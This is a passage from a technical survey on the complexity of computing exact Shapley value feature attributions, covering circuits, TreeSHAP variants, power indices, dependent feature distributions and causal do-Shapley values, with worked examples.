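Hardness also depends on how a function is represented, and may disappear when the same function is represented differently. Arenas and colleagues mention that other researchers have converted Bayesian classifiers, binary neural networks and random forests into circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable. Shapley values can be computed from such a circuit in time polynomial in its size. The conversion itself can take a lot of computation, and under the usual assumptions no method can convert every DNF formula in polynomial time, since counting a formula's satisfying assignments would then be easy. The only way to find out whether a particular model can be converted efficiently may be to try it.

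A #P-hardness proof makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an exponential-time algorithm that is much faster than $2^n$. For example, an algorithm that takes $1.1^n$ steps would need fewer than 14,000 steps for a hundred features.

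## Polynomial-time algorithms for decision trees and Boolean circuits

The hardness proofs compute the expected prediction from the Shapley values. For independent features, Van den Broeck and colleagues also show how to compute Shapley values from expected predictions, so a class of models allows polynomial-time computation of Shapley values exactly when it allows polynomial-time computation of expected predictions. Decision trees and some kinds of circuit meet this condition, and direct algorithms for them are faster than the general reduction.

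### Recovering coalition sums by interpolation

The weight of a coalition in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so an algorithm needs only the total value of the coalitions of each size, not the value of each coalition.

Take binary features and the input $(1,\dots,1)$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ equals 1. Let $F_1$ and $F_0$ be the model with feature $i$ fixed at 1 and at 0, so that both are functions of the other $m = n-1$ features. For a function $G$ of these features, let $V_k(G)$ be the sum of $\mathbb{E}[G \mid X_S = x_S]$ over all coalitions $S$ with $k$ members. Independence then gives

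$$\phi_i = (1-p_i)\sum_{k=0}^{m}\frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{n!}\,\bigl(V_k(F_1)-V_k(F_0)\bigr).$$

Each $V_k$ can have exponentially many terms, but a change of distribution gives access to all of them together. Choose a number $z > 0$. Let each of the $m$ features independently keep its value from $x$ with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise take a random value from its own distribution. The features are still independent, and feature $j$ now equals 1 with probability $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$. The features that kept their values form a random coalition, and each coalition of size $k$ has probability $z^k/(1+z)^m$. If $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the expectation under this new distribution, then

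$$(1+z)^m\,\mathbb{E}_z[G] = V_0 + V_1z + V_2z^2 + \cdots + V_mz^m.$$

An oracle for expected predictions gives the left side for any $z$. It also works for $F_1$ and $F_0$, because setting $p_i$ to 1 or 0 fixes feature $i$. The right side is a polynomial of degree $m$, so *interpolation* recovers its coefficients from its values at $m+1$ different points.

For feature 1 of the running example, $F_0$ is always 0 and $F_1$ is $x_2$ OR $x_3$. With $z = 1$, features 2 and 3 each equal 1 with probability 3/4, so $F_1$ is true with probability 15/16 and the left side is $4 \times 15/16 = 15/4$. With $z = 2$ and $z = 3$ it is 35/4 and 63/4. The only polynomial of degree two through these points is $3/4 + 2z + z^2$. Its coefficients are the sums of the coalition values for {1}, for {1,2} and {1,3}, and for {1,2,3}. The formula then gives

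$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac16\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot1\right)=\tfrac{11}{24}.$$

For each feature, this takes a number of oracle calls proportional to $n$, plus on the order of $n^3$ steps to solve the linear system for the coefficients. The system has a *Vandermonde matrix*, in which each row lists the powers of one value of $z$. The system can always be solved if the values of $z$ are distinct, although rounding errors can make the computed answer inaccurate.

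The theorem assumes that each feature takes finitely many values. To handle more than two values, Van den Broeck and colleagues replace each feature with a binary one that records whether it matches the input. Computing averages from Shapley values, the opposite direction, also requires that a single prediction take polynomial time. The oracle has to accept every product distribution, because a procedure that only works when each feature equals 1 with probability 1/2 can't supply the other points for the interpolation.

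### Models with easy expectations

Linear regression is the simplest case. For $f(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n$, adding feature $i$ to a coalition replaces $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ with $w_ix_i$ and leaves all other terms as they were. The change is the same for every coalition, so averaging has no effect:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr).$$

Van den Broeck and colleagues credit this closed form to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014). For $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, when each feature has mean 1/2, the Shapley values are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. They sum to 2, which is the prediction 4 minus the average prediction 2. Under the interventional value function, the formula holds even when features are dependent, because linearity of expectation does not require independence.

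The expected prediction of a decision tree is nearly as easy to compute. Each input ends in exactly one leaf, so the expectation is the sum over leaves of the leaf's prediction times the probability of reaching it. With independent features, that probability is a product of one factor per feature on the path. By linearity, the same method works for sums of trees, such as random forests that average their trees. Factorization machines, which add products of features to a linear regression, are also easy, because the expectation of a product of independent features is the product of their expectations.

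Linearity no longer helps when the model applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A boosted classifier often sums the outputs of many trees and applies the logistic function to the total. If every tree tests a single binary feature, this is logistic regression, whose Shapley values are #P-hard to compute on the probability scale.

Fast exact methods also exist outside these classes. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) lists algorithms for Gaussian processes, product-kernel methods and graph neural networks, among others, and notes that exact computation is generally feasible only when the model has structure to exploit.

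### Model counting without adjustable probabilities

The interpolation changes the feature probabilities from one oracle call to the next. In *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023) studied whether plain model counting is enough to compute Shapley values. Their value function is the Boolean function itself, with present features set to 1 and absent ones to 0, which is the baseline value function at the input $(1,\dots,1)$ with reference $(0,\dots,0)$. The question had been open in database research, where the players are rows of a database and the function indicates whether a query is true.

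Their method changes the formula instead of the probabilities. It replaces every feature with an OR of $\ell$ new features. Of the $2^\ell$ settings of these new features, one makes the OR false and $2^\ell-1$ make it true. Each original input with $k$ ones therefore corresponds to $(2^\ell-1)^k$ inputs of the new formula. If $N_k$ is the number of inputs with $k$ ones that make the original formula true, the new formula has

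$$N_0 + (2^\ell-1)N_1 + (2^\ell-1)^2N_2 + \cdots + (2^\ell-1)^nN_n$$

solutions. This is again a polynomial, now evaluated at $2^\ell-1$ instead of $z$, so counting the solutions for $n+1$ values of $\ell$ reveals every $N_k$. For the running example, $\ell = 1, 2, 3, 4$ gives 3, 45, 441 and 3,825 solutions. The resulting equations have the solution $N_2 = 2$, $N_3 = 1$ and $N_0 = N_1 = 0$, which is correct, since the formula is true on $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$.

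The Shapley value of feature $i$ follows from these counts for the formula with $i$ fixed at 1 and at 0. With $x_1 = 1$, the example becomes $x_2$ OR $x_3$, which is true on two inputs with one 1 and on one input with two 1s. With $x_1 = 0$, the formula is never true. So $\phi_1 = \tfrac16\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot1 = \tfrac23$, which matches the baseline value found earlier.

Kara and colleagues also prove the converse. Since the efficiency property doesn't yield a count for the baseline value function, they keep one feature as it is, replace the others with ORs, and query the Shapley oracle on the resulting formulas. Solving the equations for each feature in turn lets them compute $N_1$ from $N_0$, then $N_2$ from $N_1$, and so on. Computing baseline Shapley values and counting are therefore equally hard for any class of formulas closed under these replacements.

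Deterministic and decomposable circuits are an example. A plain OR of new features $a$, $b$ and $c$ isn't deterministic, since several of them can be 1 at once, but the equivalent

$$a\ \text{OR}\ \bigl(\text{NOT } a\ \text{AND}\ (b\ \text{OR}\ (\text{NOT } b\ \text{AND}\ c))\bigr)$$

is. Its size grows only in proportion to the number of new features. Since counting is easy for these circuits, baseline Shapley values are too.

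### The circuit algorithm, gate by gate

Arenas and colleagues give a direct algorithm for deterministic and decomposable circuits with independent features, each with its own probability of being 1.

The algorithm first rewrites the circuit so that every AND and OR gate has two inputs. It then works upwards from the features, storing a short list of numbers at each gate. For a gate $g$ that depends on $r$ features, entry $k$ of the list, written $g_k$, is the sum of the gate's expected value over all coalitions of $k$ of those features. The list has $r+1$ entries, and each kind of gate has its own rule:

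- **A feature $y$** has two entries. Entry 0 is the probability that $y = 1$, because the feature is absent. Entry 1 is the value of $y$ in the input being explained.
- **A constant** depends on no features, so its only entry is the constant itself.
- **A NOT gate** with input $h$ has $g_k = \binom{r}{k} - h_k$. The expected value of the negation is 1 minus the original, and there are $\binom{r}{k}$ coalitions of size $k$.
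- **An AND gate** with inputs $h$ and $h'$ has $g_k = h_0h'_k + h_1h'_{k-1} + \cdots + h_kh'_0$, where missing entries count as 0. The inputs share no features, because the circuit is decomposable, so every coalition splits into one part for each input. Independence means that the two expected values multiply.
- **An OR gate** has $g_k = h_k + h'_k$ if both inputs depend on the same features. Determinism allows the addition, since at most one of the inputs can be true.

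If one branch of an OR gate lacks some of the gate's features, that branch's list is too short. Adding an always-true circuit containing the missing features, such as $y$ OR NOT $y$, fixes this but can make the circuit larger by a factor of up to $n$. The faster version of the algorithm corrects the list instead. If $t$ features are missing, entry $k$ of the corrected list is $\sum_j h_j\binom{t}{k-j}$, because a coalition of size $k$ can contain $j$ of the branch's own features and any $k-j$ of the missing ones.

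The rules are simpler if we read each list's entries as the coefficients of a polynomial in $z$. An AND gate multiplies two polynomials, and each missing feature multiplies a polynomial by $1+z$. Van den Broeck and colleagues recover the output gate's polynomial by interpolation. The circuit algorithm computes the coefficients directly, so it doesn't need to change probabilities or solve a linear system.

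As two disjoint rules, the running example is

$$(x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_2)\ \text{OR}\ (x_1\ \text{AND NOT } x_2\ \text{AND}\ x_3).$$

The two rules can't both be true, because they disagree on $x_2$. Also, no feature appears in more than one input of the same AND gate. To explain feature 1, the algorithm processes the circuit once with $x_1 = 1$ and once with $x_1 = 0$. The run with $x_1 = 0$ gives only zeros. With $x_1 = 1$, the circuit reduces to $x_2$ OR (NOT $x_2$ AND $x_3$), and the lists are as follows.

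| Gate | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 | |
| $x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 | |
| NOT $x_2$ | 1/2 | 0 | |
| NOT $x_2$ AND $x_3$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_2$, corrected for the missing $x_3$ | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| OR (output) | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |

The last row has the same coefficients as before and again gives $\phi_1 = 11/24$. For feature 2, the output list is 1/2, 3/2, 1 when $x_2 = 1$ and 1/4, 1, 1 when $x_2 = 0$. The differences are 1/4, 1/2 and 0, so

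$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac1{12}.$$

Feature 3 has the same output lists and the same Shapley value. When a feature is 0 in the input being explained, the factor $1-p_i$ in front of the sum becomes $-p_i$, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

The AND rule takes the most computation, since combining two lists of up to $n$ entries requires about $n^2$ multiplications. Arenas and colleagues therefore state a running time of order $|C|\,n^2$ for one feature, where $|C|$ is the number of connections in the circuit and each arithmetic operation counts as one step. Repeating the procedure for all features takes order $|C|\,n^3$. An earlier version by Arenas and colleagues handles the special case where every feature equals 1 with probability 1/2. It counts the accepted inputs that agree with the explained one on exactly $k$ features. At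 the input $(1,\dots,1)$, these are the counts $N_k$ of the previous subsection.

### Representations that compile into circuits

A decision tree over binary features is a circuit of this kind in all but name. A node that tests $x$ and continues to subtree $A$ if $x = 0$ or $B$ if $x = 1$ becomes

$$(\text{NOT } x\ \text{AND}\ A)\ \text{OR}\ (x\ \text{AND}\ B).$$

The two branches require different values of $x$, so the OR is deterministic. The ANDs are decomposable as long as the subtrees don't test $x$ again, and a second test of a binary feature on the same path is redundant. The conversion takes linear time. A tree that tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$ turns into the circuit for the running example once the branches that always end in 0 are removed.

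The same construction works for *binary decision diagrams*, in which different paths can lead to the same node, so a repeated subtree needs to be stored only once. An *ordered* binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests the features in the same order on every path. A *free* one (FBDD) allows the order to vary but never tests a feature twice on a path. A deterministic and decomposable circuit that applies NOT only to features is in *deterministic decomposable negation normal form* (d-DNNF). Van den Broeck and colleagues add formulas in conjunctive normal form with bounded treewidth, meaning the pattern in which clauses share features is close to a tree. These formulas can be translated efficiently into OBDDs.

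Sharing can make a circuit far smaller than an equivalent decision tree. A formula that requires at least one 1 in each of 50 pairs of features needs a decision tree with at least $2^{50}$ leaves. In a circuit, each pair becomes $y$ OR (NOT $y$ AND $z$), which takes two features and three gates. Another 49 AND gates join the pairs, for a total of 299 nodes. Arenas and colleagues stress that their theorem for circuits is therefore much stronger than a theorem for trees.

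They also extend the algorithm to features with any finite number of values by letting the circuit's inputs be conditions of the form $x = v$. This covers numerical features in a tree, because the tree splits their range into only finitely many intervals. The prediction in their theorem is still 0 or 1, but a regression tree is a weighted sum of such functions, one for each leaf, so by linearity its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

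### TreeSHAP and its value function

In a decision tree, most features are irrelevant to any given leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which exploits this to run in time of order $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. The number of features doesn't appear in this bound. For 500 trees of depth 8 with 256 leaves each, $TLD^2$ is about 8 million.

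TreeSHAP defines the value of a coalition by a walk down the tree. If a node tests a feature in the coalition, the walk follows the branch that matches $x$. Otherwise, it takes both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of the node's training rows that went down each branch. Walking the tree separately for every coalition would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP handles all coalitions in one descent by recording what proportion of them reaches each node. It keeps a separate record for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size.

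This rule defines a *path-dependent* value function. If the features are independent and the training shares match their probabilities, it agrees with the conditional and interventional value functions. Otherwise it can differ from both. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this with a dataset of six rows, in which $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ occur twice each and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ once each. The tree tests $x_1$ first. Among the three rows with $x_2 = 0$, two have $x_1 = 0$, so a conditional expectation should give the prediction at $(0,0)$ a weight of 2/3. The walk gives it 1/2, because the weights at the root are computed from all six rows instead of only those with $x_2 = 0$.

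For a tree that computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$ on the same data, testing $x_1$ first, the empty coalition has value $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$ at the input $(1,1)$. The coalition {1} has value 2/3, as under the conditional rule, and {2} has value 1/2, as under the interventional rule. The Shapley values are therefore 5/12 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. Both the conditional and the interventional value functions give the features the same Shapley value, 1/3, because the features play the same role in the model and the data. Testing $x_2$ first would give the same predictions but swap the path-dependent Shapley values. TreeSHAP is exact for its own value function, but that function depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions.

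A variant of the algorithm avoids this dependence. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains how it works with a fixed reference input $r$, which gives the baseline value function. Averaging the results over many reference rows gives the interventional one, with an amount of work proportional to the number of rows. For a single reference, each leaf has a simple formula. Let $A$ be the set of features whose tests on the path only $x$ passes, and $B$ the set of those whose tests only $r$ passes. If every other feature on the path passes its tests under both inputs, a coalition reaches the leaf exactly when it contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. With $a$ and $b$ for the sizes of these sets, counting arrival orders shows that a leaf with prediction 1 contributes

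$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } A \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } B.$$

If some feature fails its tests under both inputs, no coalition reaches the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. In the running example with reference $(0,0,0)$, the rule $x_1$ AND $x_2$ gives 1/2 each to features 1 and 2. The rule $x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$ AND $x_3$ gives 1/6 each to features 1 and 3 and $-1/3$ to feature 2. The totals are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which match the baseline values from the first section.

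### Linear TreeSHAP

*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the path-dependent value function but reduces the time per tree from order $LD^2$ to order $LD$, without using more memory. The algorithm first splits the tree into one rule per leaf. Each rule predicts the leaf's value if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise, so the tree is the sum of its rules.

Let $c$ be a rule's value for the empty coalition, which is the leaf's prediction times all the training shares along its path. Adding feature $j$ to a coalition multiplies the rule's value by $q_j$. If $x$ passes every test on $j$ along the path, those tests no longer reduce the value, so $q_j$ is 1 divided by the product of their shares. If $x$ fails any of them, $q_j = 0$. The rule's value for a coalition $S$ is therefore $c \prod_{j \in S} q_j$.

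For a path with $d$ different features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ for this rule is

$$\phi_i = \frac{c\,(q_i-1)}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{e_k}{\binom{d-1}{k}},$$

where $e_k$ is the sum, over all sets of $k$ other features on the path, of the product of their $q_j$. These sums are the coefficients of a polynomial, as *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains: $e_k$ is the coefficient of $y^k$ in the product of the factors $1+q_jy$ for $j \ne i$. Yu and colleagues use factors $q_j+y$, which give the same coefficients in reverse order and the same Shapley value.

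In the running example with training shares of 1/2, the rule $x_1$ AND $x_2$ has $c = 1/4$ and $q_1 = q_2 = 2$. The other rule has $c = 1/8$, $q_1 = q_3 = 2$ and $q_2 = 0$. For feature 2 in the second rule, the polynomial is $(1+2y)^2 = 1+4y+4y^2$, and the formula gives $-\tfrac1{24}\left(1+\tfrac42+4\right) = -\tfrac7{24}$. All contributions together are:

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
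|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| $x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$ AND $x_3$ | 1/12 | −7/24 | 1/12 |
| Total | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Treating every leaf separately would still take order $LD^2$ steps, since there are $L$ leaves, up to $D$ features on each path and up to $D$ coefficients for each feature. The algorithm saves time by combining the work for leaves whose paths overlap. It adds up the polynomials of all leaves below an edge, then divides the sum once by the factor for that edge's feature. A tree has fewer than $2L$ edges, so about $2L$ divisions are enough. If a path tests the same feature again lower down, the algorithm subtracts the contribution of the earlier edge so that only the last test counts.

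Leaves at different depths have polynomials of different degrees, which can't be added directly. The algorithm first multiplies the lower-degree ones by powers of $1+y$ to match the degrees. This is equivalent to adding features that the rule ignores, for which $q_j = 1$, and such features don't affect the Shapley values of the others.

With polynomials stored as coefficients, multiplication and division take order $D \log D$ steps, and the whole algorithm takes order $LD \log D$. Yu and colleagues remove the logarithm by storing each polynomial as its values at $D+1$ fixed points, so that polynomials can be added, multiplied or divided point by point. The final weighted sum of coefficients becomes a weighted sum of the stored values, with weights that come from a Vandermonde matrix and are the same for every leaf of a given degree. The method thus relies on interpolation again, and its operation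 count does not show how accurate it is in floating-point arithmetic.

An earlier speed-up, Fast TreeSHAP v2, also takes order $LD$ steps per explained input, but it first needs order $L2^DD$ steps of preparation and stores order $L2^D$ numbers. At depth 16, $2^D$ is 65,536. *TreeGrad-Ranker* credits Karczmarz and colleagues (2022) with a counterpart of Linear TreeSHAP that has the same time and memory bounds. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the polynomial method to Shapley interactions, which assign numbers to both single features and groups of features.

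### Other attribution indices

The Shapley value is one of several rules that average a feature's effect over coalitions. Another, the *Banzhaf value*, gives all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other features the same weight. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, study a family of such rules that they call simple power indices, which includes both. They show that the reduction by Van den Broeck and colleagues extends to every index in the family, so all of them are tractable whenever expected predictions are.

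The Banzhaf value can be computed without interpolation. Weighting all coalitions equally is the same as including each of the other features with probability 1/2, which is the changed distribution with $z = 1$. In the running example, features 2 and 3 then equal 1 with probability 3/4, and $x_2$ OR $x_3$ is true with probability 15/16. The Banzhaf value of feature 1 is half of that, 15/32. Features 2 and 3 get 3/32 each. The Banzhaf values sum to 21/32, while the Shapley values sum to 20/32, because the Banzhaf value lacks the efficiency property.

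If an index is not efficient, recovering the expected prediction from it requires another argument. Barceló and colleagues find that this argument needs the condition $q_0 > 0$, where $q_0$ is the weight of the empty coalition. Without this condition, the recovery can fail, as it does for an index that scores feature $i$ by putting all its weight on the coalition of all other features. For independent binary features, this index is $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ when only feature $i$ is random, so it takes only two evaluations of the model, even for a logistic regression or a DNF formula whose expected prediction is #P-hard to compute.

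Interaction indices measure the joint effect of a set of features beyond their separate effects. Barceló and colleagues show that *Bernoulli* interaction indices can be computed from a fixed number of expected predictions when the size of the set is constant. For a pair of features, the index compares four cases (both features present, only the first, only the second, and neither), and each case requires one expected prediction. The number of cases doubles with each added feature, so this method is practical only for small sets.

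## How the feature distribution and the value function change the cost

The circuit algorithm and the reduction from expected predictions both assume independent features, but real features are rarely independent. For example, older applicants tend to earn more, and people who earn more can borrow more. When features are dependent, conditional Shapley values can be far harder to compute than interventional ones, even for a model that returns one of its features unchanged.

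### Returning one feature under naive Bayes

In a *naive Bayes* distribution, one central feature $X_0$ influences all the others, which are independent of each other once $X_0$ is fixed. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that under such distributions it is NP-hard to decide whether the conditional Shapley value of $x_0$ exceeds a given threshold, even for the model $f(x) = x_0$, which ignores every other feature.

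Bayes' rule shows where the difficulty comes from. Let $p$ be the probability that $X_0 = 1$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that $X_i = 1$ when $X_0$ is 1 and when it is 0. At the input $(1,\dots,1)$, a coalition that contains $x_0$ has value 1. Any other coalition has value

$$v(S) = \Pr(X_0 = 1 \mid X_S = x_S) = \sigma\Bigl(\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} + \sum_{i \in S}\ln\tfrac{a_i}{b_i}\Bigr).$$

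Although the model is trivial, its value function is a logistic regression whose inputs indicate which features are present. Each $v(S)$ is easy to compute, but averaging them over all coalitions is like averaging a logistic regression over all inputs. The hardness proof is again a reduction from number partitioning.

For example, let $x_1$ be the central feature, equal to 1 with probability 1/2, and let $x_2$ and $x_3$ each match it with probability 3/4. With $f = x_1$, the empty coalition has value 1/2, {2} and {3} have value 3/4, {2,3} has value 9/10, and every coalition containing feature 1 has value 1. The conditional Shapley values are 17/60, 13/120 and 13/120, so the two features that $f$ does not use get more than 40% of the total. By the formula for linear regression, the interventional values are 1/2, 0 and 0.

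Choosing a simpler class of models doesn't avoid this problem, because the theorem covers every class that contains a function of $x_0$ alone, including linear regression and decision trees. It also covers every class of distributions that contains naive Bayes, such as Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth.

### A data set as the distribution

Practitioners often use the data set itself as the distribution, giving each of its $m$ rows probability $1/m$. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional Shapley values under this *empirical distribution* is #P-hard, again for models that return a single feature. The problem is hard even though only $m$ inputs are possible and one pass over the rows gives the average prediction of any model.

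At the input $(1,\dots,1)$, $v(S)$ is the average of $f$ over the rows that have a 1 in every column of $S$. The proof encodes which rows match the input on which columns in a formula with a variable $U_i$ for each row, a variable $V_j$ for each column, and a clause $U_i$ OR $V_j$ wherever row $i$ has a 0 in column $j$. Setting $U_i = 0$ selects row $i$, and setting $V_j = 0$ puts column $j$ in the coalition. The formula is true exactly when every selected row matches the input on the whole coalition, and counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard. Since a small decision tree can represent any empirical distribution, the result also implies that, under the usual assumptions, TreeSHAP cannot be modified to compute exact conditional values in polynomial time.

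The interventional value function is much easier here, because it never has to find matching rows:

$$v(S) = \frac1m\sum_{r}f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Each term is a baseline value function with row $r$ as the reference, so by additivity the interventional Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values, as in interventional TreeSHAP. If the rows are the eight possible inputs of the running example, once each, the calculation at $(1,1,1)$ is as follows.

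| Reference row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 001, 010 and 011 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 101, 110 and 111 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the eight rows | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Averaging only the rows 000, 001, 110 and 111, where $x_2 = x_1$, gives 5/12, 1/24 and 1/24, which are the interventional values from the first section. The argument works for every model whose baseline values are easy to compute, not only for trees.

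### Chains of features

Conditional Shapley values can be tractable even when features are dependent. In a *Markov chain*, the features have an order, and each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for conditional Shapley values under such distributions. The algorithm covers decision trees, DNF formulas with mutually exclusive terms, and weighted automata.

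A *weighted automaton* reads its input one symbol at a time. It starts with a vector, at each step multiplies it by the current symbol's matrix, and combines the final entries into a number. The other two kinds of model can be converted into automata. The running example becomes an automaton that accepts the strings 110, 111 and 101.

The model $f = x_0$ shows why a chain is easier than naive Bayes. In a chain, only the nearest present feature on each side of $x_0$ affects the conditional distribution of $x_0$, so $v(S)$ takes at most about $n^2$ different values. Under naive Bayes, every present feature affects that distribution, so $v(S)$ may take $2^n$ different values.

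For general automata, the algorithm needs the probability of an input given a coalition. This is the input's probability divided by the probability of the coalition's values, or zero if the input doesn't match those values. Automata can add and multiply but have no general way to divide, and Marzouk and de la Higuera call this the main obstacle. In a chain, the probability of the coalition's values is a product with one factor for each pair of neighbouring present features. Its reciprocal is also a product, which an automaton can compute by storing the last present feature. The theorem assumes that all transition probabilities are positive, which excludes exact copies but allows features that match with probability 0.999. The construction also works for chains in which each feature depends on a small fixed number of predecessors.

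Suppose that in the running example $x_1$ is 1 with probability 1/2, $x_2$ matches $x_1$ with probability 3/4, and $x_3$ matches $x_2$ with probability 3/4. At $(1,1,1)$, the Shapley values are:

| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 31/96 | 16/96 | 10/96 |
| Interventional | 39/96 | 9/96 | 9/96 |

Features 2 and 3 have the same role in the formula, and their interventional values are equal. The conditional value of feature 2 is larger than that of feature 3 because $x_2$ is next to $x_1$ in the chain and so carries more information about it.

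### Hidden Markov distributions

In a *hidden Markov model*, an unobserved state follows a Markov chain, and each feature depends only on the state at its position. Hidden Markov distributions include all the previous ones. For an empirical distribution, the hidden state is a row number that never changes, and the features are that row's entries. For naive Bayes, the hidden state is the value of $X_0$. Conditional values are therefore hard under hidden Markov distributions, even for a decision tree with a single test.

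*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* shows that interventional and baseline values can still be computed in polynomial time for weighted automata, decision trees, sums of trees and linear regression. The proof uses one automaton for the Shapley weights, one for the distribution of the replacement values and one for the model. A fourth checks that the model's input takes the features in the coalition from $x$ and the rest from the replacement. Multiplying these automata and summing over all strings gives the Shapley value. This requires no division because the distribution of the replacement values doesn't depend on the coalition.

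The table below combines these results with those for independent features. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The baseline value function uses no distribution, so its entries are the same in every column.

| Model | Value function | Independent | Markov chain | Data set | Hidden Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees, weighted automata | Baseline | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
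| | Interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| | Conditional | polynomial | polynomial if all transitions are possible | hard | hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote, sigmoid neural networks | All three | hard | hard | hard | hard |

For the models in the upper rows, whether exact computation is feasible on a data set depends on the value function. To get exact conditional values for these models, an analyst must use a simpler model of the dependence between features, such as a chain. Otherwise, the analyst must accept estimates.

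### Local and global explanations

All the values so far are *local*, meaning each explains one prediction. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* also studies a *global* version, which averages a feature's local Shapley value over inputs drawn from the distribution. It proves that the global interventional and baseline values can be computed in polynomial time for the same models and distributions as the local ones.

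This result is of limited use for the interventional value function, because the global values are always zero. The explained input and the replacement come from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average, and a coalition has the same average value as its complement. The average change when feature $i$ joins $S$ is therefore the opposite of the average change when $i$ joins the other features outside $S$. The two changes have equal weights, so they cancel. Global conditional values are also zero, because the average of a conditional expectation is the overall expectation for every coalition.

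Global baseline values don't cancel in this way. In the running example, with reference $(0,0,0)$ and uniform inputs, they are 5/24, 1/12 and 1/12, which sum to the average prediction of 3/8. They are at least as hard to compute as the local values if the distribution can be a data set, because the global value for a data set with one row is the local value for that row. These theorems don't cover averages of absolute Shapley values, which analysts often plot as feature importance.

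### Trees that add and trees that vote

Tree ensembles appear on both sides of the table because they can combine their trees in two ways. If the ensemble outputs a weighted sum of its trees' outputs, then by additivity its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the trees' Shapley values. If the trees vote and the ensemble outputs the winning class, the output is a threshold applied to the sum of the votes, so additivity no longer applies.

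Van den Broeck and colleagues listed random forests among the tractable models. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*, point out that the argument for this relies on linearity, so it assumes regression. For classification, they prove that the Shapley values of forests are #P-hard to compute, whether the trees' votes are equal or weighted. The same holds for boosted trees that output a class, because they can simulate a forest with equal votes.

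The construction turns a CNF formula with $t$ clauses into a forest. Each clause gets a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and another $t-1$ trees always vote 0. If all clauses are true, the forest outputs 1 by $t$ votes to $t-1$. If any clause is false, 0 gets at least $t$ votes and the forest outputs 0. The forest therefore computes the formula exactly, so one can use the efficiency property to compute the number of solutions from its Shapley values.

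A forest of three trees computes the running example $f$ by majority vote. One tree computes $x_1$, one computes $x_2$ OR $x_3$, and one always votes 0. With independent uniform features, the Shapley values for the majority class are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. If the forest instead outputs the average of its trees, the prediction is 2/3 and the values are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/24. An analyst can stay in the tractable case by explaining the average score instead of the class, but the values then explain how strong the support was, not which class won.

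Very small forests are an exception. Three trees with 256 leaves each can merge into one tree with at most $256^3$ leaves, about 17 million. Each further tree multiplies this bound by 256, so merging soon becomes impractical.

Even baseline Shapley values are hard to compute when a model combines votes. Let the explained input be all ones and the reference all zeros, so that every coalition corresponds to a different input. Let the forest above have an additional feature $y$, and let each clause's tree vote 1 only if the clause is true and $y = 1$. Adding $y$ to a coalition changes the output exactly when the coalition corresponds to a solution of the formula. The Shapley value of $y$ is therefore positive if and only if a solution exists, which is NP-hard to decide. For sigmoid networks, the proof uses weighted voting games, where it is hard to decide whether a player's votes can ever change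 the outcome.

### Interventions in a causal model

The interventional value function changes some inputs of the model and leaves the distribution of the others alone. In the world, changing one variable often changes others. A *structural causal model* describes this with a graph of arrows from causes to effects and a rule that computes each variable from its causes and random noise. The *do-Shapley value* explains an outcome $Y$ of such a system with the value function

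$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)],$$

where "do" means setting the variables in $S$ by force, whatever their usual causes, and letting the effects spread along the arrows.

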